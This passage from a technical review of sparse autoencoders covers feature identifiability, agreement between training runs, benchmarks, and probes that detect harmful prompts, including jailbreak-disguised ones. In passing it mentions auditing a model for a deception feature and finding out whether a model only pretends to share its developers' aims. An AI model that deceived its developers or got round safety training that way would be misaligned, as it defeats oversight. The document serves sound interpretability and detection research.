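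They also add a penalty on overlap between atoms. If two active atoms point in similar directions, it is hard to tell how much of the activation belongs to each. The restricted isometry property limits this problem by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, the activation that a code produces must have roughly the same length as the code. Like the spark condition, this is not feasible to check for every group of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups that actually arise, namely the active atoms of any two inputs taken together. During training they use a shortcut. For each input, they take the 40 active atoms and the 40 runners-up, and penalise

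(1/80) × the sum of (dᵢ · dⱼ)² over all ordered pairs i ≠ j

where dᵢ · dⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two atoms. On Pythia-160M, this reduced the quantity from 0.183 to 0.114. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would average 79/768, or about 0.103, so the penalised atoms overlap only slightly more than random ones. But this is an average, and the theorem concerns the worst group. A low average does not rule out an occasional group in which some atoms nearly duplicate others.

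The remaining change is to the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes each coefficient separately. If the atoms for "cat" and "tiger" overlap, a picture of a tiger will also produce a sizeable coefficient for "cat", and the encoder cannot go back and correct it. The multistep encoder, which Nelson and colleagues adapted from work by Gregor and LeCun in 2010, repeats the calculation five times:

new z = the k largest entries of Cz + W(x − b)

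Here W is the usual encoder matrix and b is a constant vector. The learned matrix C adjusts each coefficient based on which atoms are currently active.

The near-identifiability theorem described earlier applies to pairs of SAEs like these if their reconstruction error is tiny. Its proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. The active atoms of an input span a flat patch of activation space, and two SAEs with very low error must have patches that nearly coincide. If two patches in one SAE share exactly one atom, the matching patches in the other SAE also share exactly one, and the two shared atoms must be nearly the same. The proof requires every atom to be the only one shared by some pair of active sets.

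Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on real activations from Pythia-160M and on artificial activations, each combining 40 of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. To compare two runs, they divided the number of atoms active in both by the number active in at least one. Each row in the table below adds one change to the row above.

| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
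|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active atoms are the same in both runs, and 0.631 means about 31.

On the artificial data, the encoder was the main obstacle. With signed coefficients alone, the dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.935 between matching atoms. When Nelson and colleagues used a standard sparse coding algorithm that chooses atoms one at a time with these dictionaries, the overlap was 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the SAE's own encoder. The multistep encoder closed this gap. However, the TopK SAE was at a disadvantage because the artificial codes included negative coefficients. It would have needed two opposite atoms for every feature, but it had only as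 many atoms as features.

On Pythia, signed coefficients gave the best agreement, and the other two changes made it worse. The full version had the best reconstruction, but its runs overlapped slightly less than those of plain TopK. The difference between its matched codes was smaller, at 0.30 against 0.49 for TopK. This suggests that its runs disagree mostly about atoms with small coefficients. On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, but the multistep encoder then lowered it to 0.356.

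Nelson and colleagues mainly blame optimisation, but they also consider that 4,096 atoms may be too few. A third possibility is that the artificial data were easy because a correct dictionary of exactly the right size existed. If Pythia's activations have no such dictionary, there may be many ways to reduce the error, and a more powerful encoder could simply find more of them.

Better agreement also brought no clear gain on SAEBench, a set of tests of how well SAEs perform in practice. All four versions were about equally good at detecting known concepts (0.906 to 0.909). In a test where researchers switch off atoms to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, plain TopK did best (0.381) and the full version did worst (0.293). Nelson and colleagues point out that this test may favour TopK, because zero more clearly means that a concept is absent when coefficients cannot be negative.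 The full version best preserved the language model's predictions, as expected from its low reconstruction error, and was slightly ahead at disabling one concept without disturbing others (0.044 against 0.043). The version with signed coefficients alone agreed best between runs but came last on three of the four tests.

These are small differences on a small model, and they do not show that agreement is useless. The changes add little training time, since the full version took about five hours to train instead of four.

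### Learning from pairs of texts

Unlike the methods so far, which use unpaired activations, the sparse shift autoencoder from the previous section learns from pairs of texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) models an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, so subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes whatever the two texts have in common. If the texts are similar reviews of the same film, but one is warm and the other harsh, the difference is mostly a multiple of the direction for sentiment. The autoencoder learns a sparse code for many such differences.

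Nobody has to label which concepts changed or know how many did. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to order and scale. The paper also explains why a weaker guarantee would be inadequate for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If we knew the concept directions only up to an invertible linear transformation L, adding the k-th learned direction would change every concept j by Lⱼₖ. With the sum-and-difference transformation from the "cat" and "car" example, one direction would make a text both more positive and more formal, and another would make it more positive but less formal. To undo L, we would need pairs that differ in only one concept, for every concept, and these are much harder to collect than pairs that differ in several.

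The method cannot separate concepts that always change together. Suppose every pair consists of a harsh restaurant review and a warm film review. If sentiment and topic change in a fixed proportion, every difference lies along the same direction. The autoencoder will learn this mixed direction as a single concept, and steering along it will make a text both more positive and more about films. If the proportion varies, the differences spread over a plane, but none lies along the sentiment or topic axis. Sparsity does not favour these axes when both concepts change in every pair.

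In both cases, we would need enough pairs in which only one of the two concepts changes, rather than more pairs like the ones we already have. Joshi and colleagues conclude more generally that we can't test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without texts in which sentiment changes and topic does not.

The method also misses any concept that stays constant in every pair. This matters a great deal to someone looking for problems nobody has thought of yet, but it may not matter to someone who wants to study sentiment and can write suitable reviews.

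### Changing the network

Researchers can also change the network so that its features are easier to separate. In the project that Barez and colleagues describe, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model together with an SAE whose atoms must be orthogonal. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) states the aim of this kind of work in its subtitle, "isolated interventions via almost orthogonal features".

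Orthogonal atoms make interventions more precise, because moving an activation along one atom doesn't change its component along another. If two atoms of length one instead have a cosine of 0.3, moving an activation by 10 along one also moves it by 3 along the other.

Small overlaps also make codes less ambiguous. If no two atoms have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, the spark condition holds whenever

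(2k − 1)μ < 1

because the overlaps within any group of 2k atoms are then too small for one atom to be a weighted sum of the others. Unlike the spark condition itself, this is easy to check, but it does not go very far. However we arrange 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair will have a cosine of at least 0.032. The argument therefore covers at most 15 active atoms, and Nelson and colleagues used 40. If the atoms were exactly perpendicular, there would be no limit on how many could be active, but there could be only 768 of them in total.

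Orthogonality does not determine a unique dictionary either, since rotating a set of perpendicular atoms gives another set of perpendicular atoms. Sparsity is still needed to identify the right rotation. Once we have a dictionary, orthogonality makes its codes clearer and interventions cleaner.

The result also may not describe the original model. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and the features may be orthogonal only because the training made them so. Even if the two models behaved identically, their features could differ, because different activations can produce exactly the same behaviour, as the word embeddings in the first section showed. An auditor who finds a feature for deception in the fine-tuned model therefore needs a further argument that the original has it too. The developer can avoid this problem by deploying the fine-tuned model instead of the original, but then has to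 accept any loss of capability from the constraint.

### What each guarantee costs

| Method | What the theory offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Correct codes if the atoms are right and features almost never coincide | Unrealistic assumptions about the features |
| Bias adaptation | An atom close to every true feature | Strong assumptions, and far more atoms than features |
| Identifiable SAE | Agreement between runs, but not necessarily with the truth | Reconstruction error far below what real SAEs achieve |
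| Sparse shift autoencoder | The concepts that varied between texts | Pairs of texts with sufficiently diverse changes |
| Fine-tuning with orthogonal atoms | Less interference between features | A different model |

Extra computing time is the smallest of these drawbacks, at least for the identifiable SAE. The others differ in how easily we can check them. Someone who collects pairs of texts can count how often two recognisable concepts changed separately. A developer can measure how much capability a fine-tuned model has lost. But we can't measure how often a language model's true features coincide without already knowing those features, which the method is meant to find.

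Dorrell's conditions partly avoid this problem. They follow from the training objective, so researchers can test an SAE against them without knowing the true features. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on data less like the training data. An SAE that fails on some data is not an optimal dictionary for those data, so a theorem about optimal dictionaries does not apply to it there. Passing is weaker evidence, because an optimal dictionary can still omit features that the network uses, such as "animal".

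## Agreement between training runs as a weaker standard

Dorrell's conditions are one way to test an SAE without knowing the true features. A simpler way is to train the SAE again from a different random start and check whether it learns the same atoms. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should do this routinely and treat agreement between runs as an essential criterion for judging SAEs, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, even where no theorem shows that the method recovers the true features.

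Their reasons are mostly practical. Working out what each atom responds to takes a lot of effort, and if the next run produces different atoms, researchers have to start again. Other teams will also struggle to reproduce a finding about an atom that their own SAE doesn't contain. When someone trains an SAE on private data, outsiders can't inspect that data, but they can at least ask whether a feature appeared in several runs.

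### How to measure agreement

The atoms of an SAE come in no particular order, so before comparing two dictionaries we have to decide which atoms correspond. Song and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient, which for two dictionaries of m atoms is

(1/m) × the largest possible sum of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over matched pairs

where each atom in one dictionary has exactly one partner in the other. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best matching. For example, suppose the first atom of one dictionary has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of the other, and the second has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. Both atoms are closest to the same partner, but only one can have it. The best matching pairs them at 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.75.

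Because of the absolute value, two atoms pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. This fits the theory, where sign does not matter, but it can overstate agreement between ordinary TopK SAEs, in which an atom and its opposite respond to different inputs.

An average score also doesn't show how agreement is spread across atoms. A score of 0.80 might mean that four fifths of the atoms are identical and the rest are unrelated, or that every atom is about 37 degrees away from its partner. The score doesn't measure agreement between codes either. Nelson and colleagues' plain TopK SAE scored 0.81, though its codes agreed much less.

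### How much runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched atoms between runs by encoder direction and, separately, by decoder direction. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

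Only 42 percent of the atoms were shared between two runs. The figure was 30 percent for runs with about 131,000 atoms on a larger model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the atoms in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. A single run therefore probably misses many features that people would find meaningful.

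Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, reached a mean correlation of about 0.80. That is far above chance, since the closest match to a given atom among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. However, they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is nearer to the best case than the typical one.

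These results conflict less than they seem to. A pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.69 counts as 0.69 in Song and colleagues' average, but Paulo and Belrose count it as a failure. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match. Their dictionary was twice as large, and they found that larger dictionaries agree less.

The two teams disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more across training runs than SAEs with a penalty on the absolute coefficients, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) relay the suggestion that this may partly depend on how many atoms are almost never active. Song and colleagues' penalised SAEs had more of these atoms, which pulled down the average agreement.

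A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. About 52 percent of the atoms reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. With a penalty instead of TopK and a similar number of active atoms, these figures were 81 percent and 0.3 percent, but the penalised SAE explained only 83 percent of the variance, against 89 percent for TopK. Longer training helped only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8 percent of the TopK atoms still almost never reappeared.

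Rare features are the least consistent. Song and colleagues grouped the atoms of their TopK SAE by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Atoms | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Frequency is still a poor guide to whether a particular atom will reappear in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this from a single run on Pythia-70M. Given one stable and one unstable atom chosen at random, frequency alone ranks them correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six simple statistics together rank them correctly 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was how close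 an atom is to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded atoms tended to reappear, which surprised Lim and colleagues. But they left out atoms active fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, so their result doesn't cover most of the range in which Song and colleagues found the weakest agreement.

All four teams fed every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes atoms easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less than these did.

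### A method can repeat the same mistake

Principal component analysis shows why agreement between runs is not by itself evidence of truth. It calculates its directions from the variances and covariances of the data, with no random start. With enough data, two runs will return almost identical directions unless two directions have nearly the same variance.

Suppose that "cat" and "car" are independent features, each active on 5 percent of inputs and equally strong, and that their directions d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.6. The variance is then largest along d₁ + d₂ and smallest along d₁ − d₂, in a ratio of 1.6 to 0.4. Principal component analysis will therefore return cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car every time, so the agreement between runs is 1. But the best matching with the true directions has cosines of 0.89 and 0.45, so the mean agreement with the truth is only 0.67. More data would not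 bring the result closer to the true directions.

We can make the test harder by changing the data between runs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using embeddings, here vectors that each represent a whole text. They compared dictionaries from five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE directions had a match in another collection's dictionary, compared with at most 15 percent, and usually about 1 percent, of principal components. The harder test therefore distinguishes the two methods, but a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would still get a perfect score.

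In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must stay close to weighted averages of typical activations, and reported that their dictionaries were more consistent across training runs. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run started with the same atoms, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting atoms, it became more consistent than the archetypal one. On Pythia-160M, the average distance between matched atoms (one minus their cosine) was 0.112 for the TopK SAE and 0.170 for the archetypal SAE. With random starts, the distance after 50 million tokens was 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

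Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend measuring the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and move closer together, something about the data or the training objective must be pulling them towards the same solution. That solution can still be wrong. For example, two perfectly trained SAEs would both get Dorrell's "cat" and "animal" hierarchy wrong in the same way.

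Song and colleagues nevertheless treat agreement as a stand-in for recovery, and even as a practical lower bound on it. This worked in their simulations. With 16 true features in 8 dimensions and an SAE of the right size, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 on recovery and the penalised SAE scored 0.63, and agreement between runs was similar to recovery for both. With 80 atoms for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. But agreement is higher than recovery in the cat and car example, so the lower bound can't hold for every method. The bound is plausible for methods whose mistakes depend mainly on the random start, but it is hard to know whether this is true of a given SAE on real activations.

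Agreement can still catch failures that other checks miss. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most atoms did not reappear in other runs, though automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. Someone who looked only at the descriptions might have thought the SAE had found something the model had learned.

### Correct dictionaries can differ

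Low agreement doesn't always mean that the runs are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features with a score of 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. They attribute this to "selection ambiguity". An SAE with more atoms than true features can learn several good approximations to the same feature, and different runs learn different ones.

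The two scores also differ in that the recovery score uses only the 80 atoms that best match the true features, while the agreement score uses all 160. If the best 80 atoms agree across runs at about 0.90, as we would expect from unrelated errors, the other 80 could average at most 0.64. Most of the disagreement would then be among atoms that aren't needed to represent the true features, but the overall agreement score doesn't show this.

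A different problem arises when many features lie in a small part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 were recovered in nearly every run, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. This is expected because so many atoms in one plane violate the spark condition. The runs often got individual atoms in the plane wrong but still found roughly the right region.

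Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this happens in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms of different runs occupy much the same subspace. They don't claim it explains every unstable atom. The subspace is also large, with an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it would not help much in working out what the feature is.

### Claims that depend on agreement

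Low agreement most undermines the claim that a single SAE has listed all of a model's features. If a third of the atoms in each run appear in none of eight others, then each run either misses many features or contains many atoms that don't correspond to features of the model. For the same reason, a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, which matters for safety audits.

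Variation between training runs also undermines comparisons between methods. Barez and colleagues point out that if two SAE designs differ less than two runs of the same design do, we can't confidently attribute the difference to the design. They recommend reporting stability across runs alongside reconstruction error.

Claims about which features matter most to a model can also depend on the training run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms usually matter little. Switching off random sets of them did much less damage than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked atoms by how much worse a language model's predictions became without them, and found that the highest-ranked atoms were unusually unstable. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 atoms had a match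 in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all atoms. The two findings are compatible because unstable atoms that matter this much make up only about 1 percent of the dictionary.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a single direction, v, that accounts for at least 93 percent of the variance in these models' activations. An SAE can rebuild 10v with one atom along v and a coefficient of 10. It can also use two atoms, (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, with coefficients of about 7.1 each, where u is any direction perpendicular to v. The u parts cancel, so the result is still 10v. Different runs can therefore use different directions for u. If we switch off the second atom, the rebuilt activation becomes 5v + 5u. The atom looks important partly because removing it leaves a u component that was not in the original activation. In four models, removing only the part of each top atom outside v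 caused 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole atom.

When Delisle and Tan took v out of the activations before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 atoms had a match in the affected models. A small penalty on the coefficients also worked, raising the figure in GPT-2 from 6 to 95 percent while barely changing sparsity or reconstruction. In this case, low agreement was a useful warning that the ranking was misleading, and it led to a fix.

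Other claims don't depend on agreement between training runs. If adding a certain direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, the effect occurs whether or not another SAE contains that direction, and researchers can test for it on new requests.

Paulo and Belrose would probably accept this. They conclude that SAE features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not as a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, it is not obvious why two useful decompositions need to match. Song and colleagues reply that high agreement is achievable and that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable across runs.

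The first reply is only partly convincing. Even in their own comparison of two TopK runs, about 17 percent of the matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58. A language model gave the descriptions in these pairs an average similarity of at most 4.1 out of 10, against 8.3 for the closer pairs. The second reply is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to reuse descriptions from one SAE to the next. But it doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, since a decomposition can be stable without being the one the model uses.

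Another objection is that insisting on stability could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are valuable at an early stage, but they want researchers to measure stability before making claims about causes, safety or a definitive set of features. This seems reasonable, though for causal claims stability can only supplement experiments that change the activations. Some people also worry that work on individual features distracts from understanding circuits, the larger computations that features take part in. Song and colleagues answer that a circuit is hard to verify if its features change from run to run.

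Rewarding agreement too directly is also risky. Smaller dictionaries agree more, so researchers could improve their scores by training SAEs that find only common features. Reporting agreement separately for common and rare features, as Song and colleagues suggest, would make this easier to notice. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was more consistent. But this method requires training several SAEs first, and it is unlikely to keep an atom found in only one run, however interesting.

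## Judging dictionaries by usefulness and legibility

A dictionary can be perfectly stable and still useless, as the example of the 4,096 arbitrary directions showed. Researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, whether people can understand the atoms, and whether the atoms help with some task. A dictionary can score well on any of these without being unique or even stable.

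### What the usual measures record

Researchers report reconstruction together with sparsity, because an SAE that uses more atoms per input can nearly always rebuild activations better. Korznikov and colleagues use explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returned the average activation would score 0. Another common measure feeds the rebuilt activations back into the language model and records how much worse its predictions become.

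To calculate automated interpretability scores, Korznikov and colleagues have a language model read up to 15 passages that strongly activate an atom and write a short description. A second copy of the model then gets 100 passages, half of which activate the atom, and uses the description to guess which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would give 0.5.

Researchers usually average these scores over randomly chosen atoms, which can overstate how interpretable a dictionary is. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that the average doesn't penalise an SAE for having atoms that are active very often and hard to interpret. A few such atoms barely change the average, even if they account for much of the SAE's activity. The team tried weighting each atom by how often it is active.

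Sparse probing tests whether single atoms track recognisable concepts. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a model's activations. In sparse probing, the probe uses only one atom or a handful, usually those whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept.

Targeted editing tests whether changing a few coefficients changes one fact and leaves others alone. In the RAVEL test, researchers take the code for "Paris" and replace some of its coefficients with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the rest, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5 for preserving everything.

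These measures can disagree. *SAEBench* (2025), the set of tests that Nelson and colleagues used, found that Matryoshka SAEs were much better than other designs at separating concepts, though slightly worse at reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so that even the smallest has to rebuild the activations reasonably well. The choice of measure also affects which designs researchers pursue. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the field advances through small comparisons between designs, with each new design building on the last winner. If the measures are noisy, researchers will spend effort on changes that only look like improvements.

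### The argument for proxy tasks

Smith and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on any of this. They looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs would have to compete with whatever else worked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The goal is to make AI safer, for example by finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. A partial understanding of the model may be enough for this.
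2. Reconstruction and sparsity do not show whether SAEs bring that goal closer, because nobody knows the true features or how much error is acceptable.
3. Performance on a well-chosen task, compared with strong alternatives, does give some indication.
4. Researchers should therefore use such tasks to decide which methods to develop.

The team has since extended the argument to interpretability research as a whole. The argument does not require a dictionary to be unique. Some people think success on proxy tasks depends on identifiability, but that is a separate claim.

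The first premise will not persuade anyone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, since a partial understanding can leave dangers undetected. The premise is much more plausible if the aim is to find some problems or fix a known one.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, most of them intended to improve reconstruction. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

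The third premise depends on the task. If every harmless prompt in a data set were a question and every harmful one an instruction, a detector of question marks would score perfectly but be useless in practice. Smith and colleagues nearly ran into this problem.

### Detecting harmful intent

They chose the task of recognising harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) disguised the request or got the model to comply.

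Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well when the prompts changed. An ordinary linear probe reads the whole activation, so it can pick up any spurious correlation in the training data. A probe that reads only a few meaningful atoms should be less likely to do this.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also hid harmful text inside harmless requests, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capitals, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words.

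Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

The SAE probes did worse. A probe using a single atom could not even fit the training data. With about 20 atoms, the probe fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

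The SAEs caused part of the problem by losing relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the reconstruction look almost perfect for this purpose.

It is less clear what the result implies about the dictionary. The model may have a feature for harmful intent that the SAE missed. Or it may have no such feature, and the linear probe may have succeeded by combining many others, in which case the SAE could have been working perfectly. Smith and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiment does not distinguish between them.

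Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even an SAE that perfectly broke activations into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was.

This criticism seems right if the experiment is used to measure recovery, but it weakens the pragmatic argument less, because someone who needs to detect harmful prompts should use the linear probe whatever the reason it works. When the team decided to cut back its SAE research, it also cited failures at other tasks and known defects of SAEs.

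The SAE was useful in one way because it exposed a flaw in the original data. One of the atoms that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before comparing the probes, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the SAE had prompted.

### Probing on 113 tasks

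Kantamneni and colleagues asked a similar question on a much larger scale. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

With many SAEs and many tasks, some SAE probe is bound to win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They measured the chosen method's performance on separate test data, first with five ordinary methods to choose from, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, and then with SAE probes added. If SAEs were helpful, adding them should have improved the test results.

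With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions, so they tried training on as few as two examples and making one answer much rarer than the other. The practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in these settings, but average performance still did not improve. SAE probes also did not beat logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

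SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single atom had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English phrase.

This atom illustrates how a feature can be real but unhelpful. The model may well represent the English phrase separately, and a perfect dictionary would then contain exactly this atom, but it would still be the wrong one for recognising living rooms in French.

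The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of data sets. This rose to 19.6 percent when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each atom's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary methods still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary methods could also use the whole text.

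The study did find some signs of value. In a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one atom's classifications seemed to differ from the labels because many labels were wrong. The combined vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from about a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression trained on the original labels also exposed the labelling errors, but the atom was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

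The two studies make a strong case against using current SAEs to detect a concept when labelled examples are available, but they provide less evidence about whether SAEs find real features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each case, the researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect. Steering also starts from a known concept, and simple prompting does better than SAEs at getting a model to talk about a chosen subject. The paper argues that SAEs are more promising when researchers are trying to discover a concept they don't already know.

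SAEs struggle to detect known concepts because they calculate their codes from activations, so the codes can't contain any information about a concept that the activations lack. An SAE can only make the existing information easier to use, and a linear probe with enough labelled examples doesn't need that help. But someone has to specify the concept before a probe can be trained to detect it.

One of their examples is what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers can train an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, select the atoms that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. In a study by Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, and human raters rated them more helpful.

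Another example comes from research on how a language model writes rhyming verse. The first line ended in "grab it", and the researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". They then intervened on the features to confirm that the model was planning its rhyme. Few people would have thought to build a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

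Unreliable atoms do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can check the results without them. If an atom leads them to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label which headlines are about protests themselves and see whether the pattern holds. This check works even if the atom missed half of the relevant headlines, though each of those misses would be an error if the atom were used as a detector.

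This is a convincing account of why SAEs can be useful without being accurate, but checking an SAE's suggestions only catches false leads. It can't reveal concepts the SAE missed, and Paulo and Belrose's comparison of training runs suggests that a single SAE misses many meaningful ones. These omissions hardly matter to someone who wants a few good hypotheses about headlines, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether a model has any other hidden problems.

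The distinction was also drawn after most of the results it explains, so we should be cautious about treating those results as confirmation of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs sometimes do well with known concepts. Simpler methods can also make discoveries, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with the mislabelled sentences.

Marks describes a third kind of task, in which we know the concept but have no data that isolate it. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person will believe. If these are the same in all our examples, no probe can learn the difference from the labels. Someone who could interpret the atoms might still be able to tell which one the model is giving.

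Marks and his collaborators tried this approach on a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They switched off features that seemed to be about gender, without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. But harder cases may have no such shortcut, and they would also have no labels for checking whether an atom meant what it seemed to mean.

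### Whether there is a true list to find

Smith and colleagues also question the aim of recovering the true features. They write that it is unclear whether "true concepts" exist.

A network might represent dates with 12 features for months and 31 for days, with one of each active for any date, or with 366 features, one for each date. If the activations for each date are the sum of a month direction and a day direction, such as "March" and "14th", a dictionary of either kind reconstructs them perfectly. The larger dictionary is sparser, with one active atom instead of two, but the smaller one captures the structure better. An SAE with room for 366 atoms might well learn the larger one.

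Looking at how the network uses the dates may not settle which list is right, because one later layer might use only the month while another treats 14 March as a special case.

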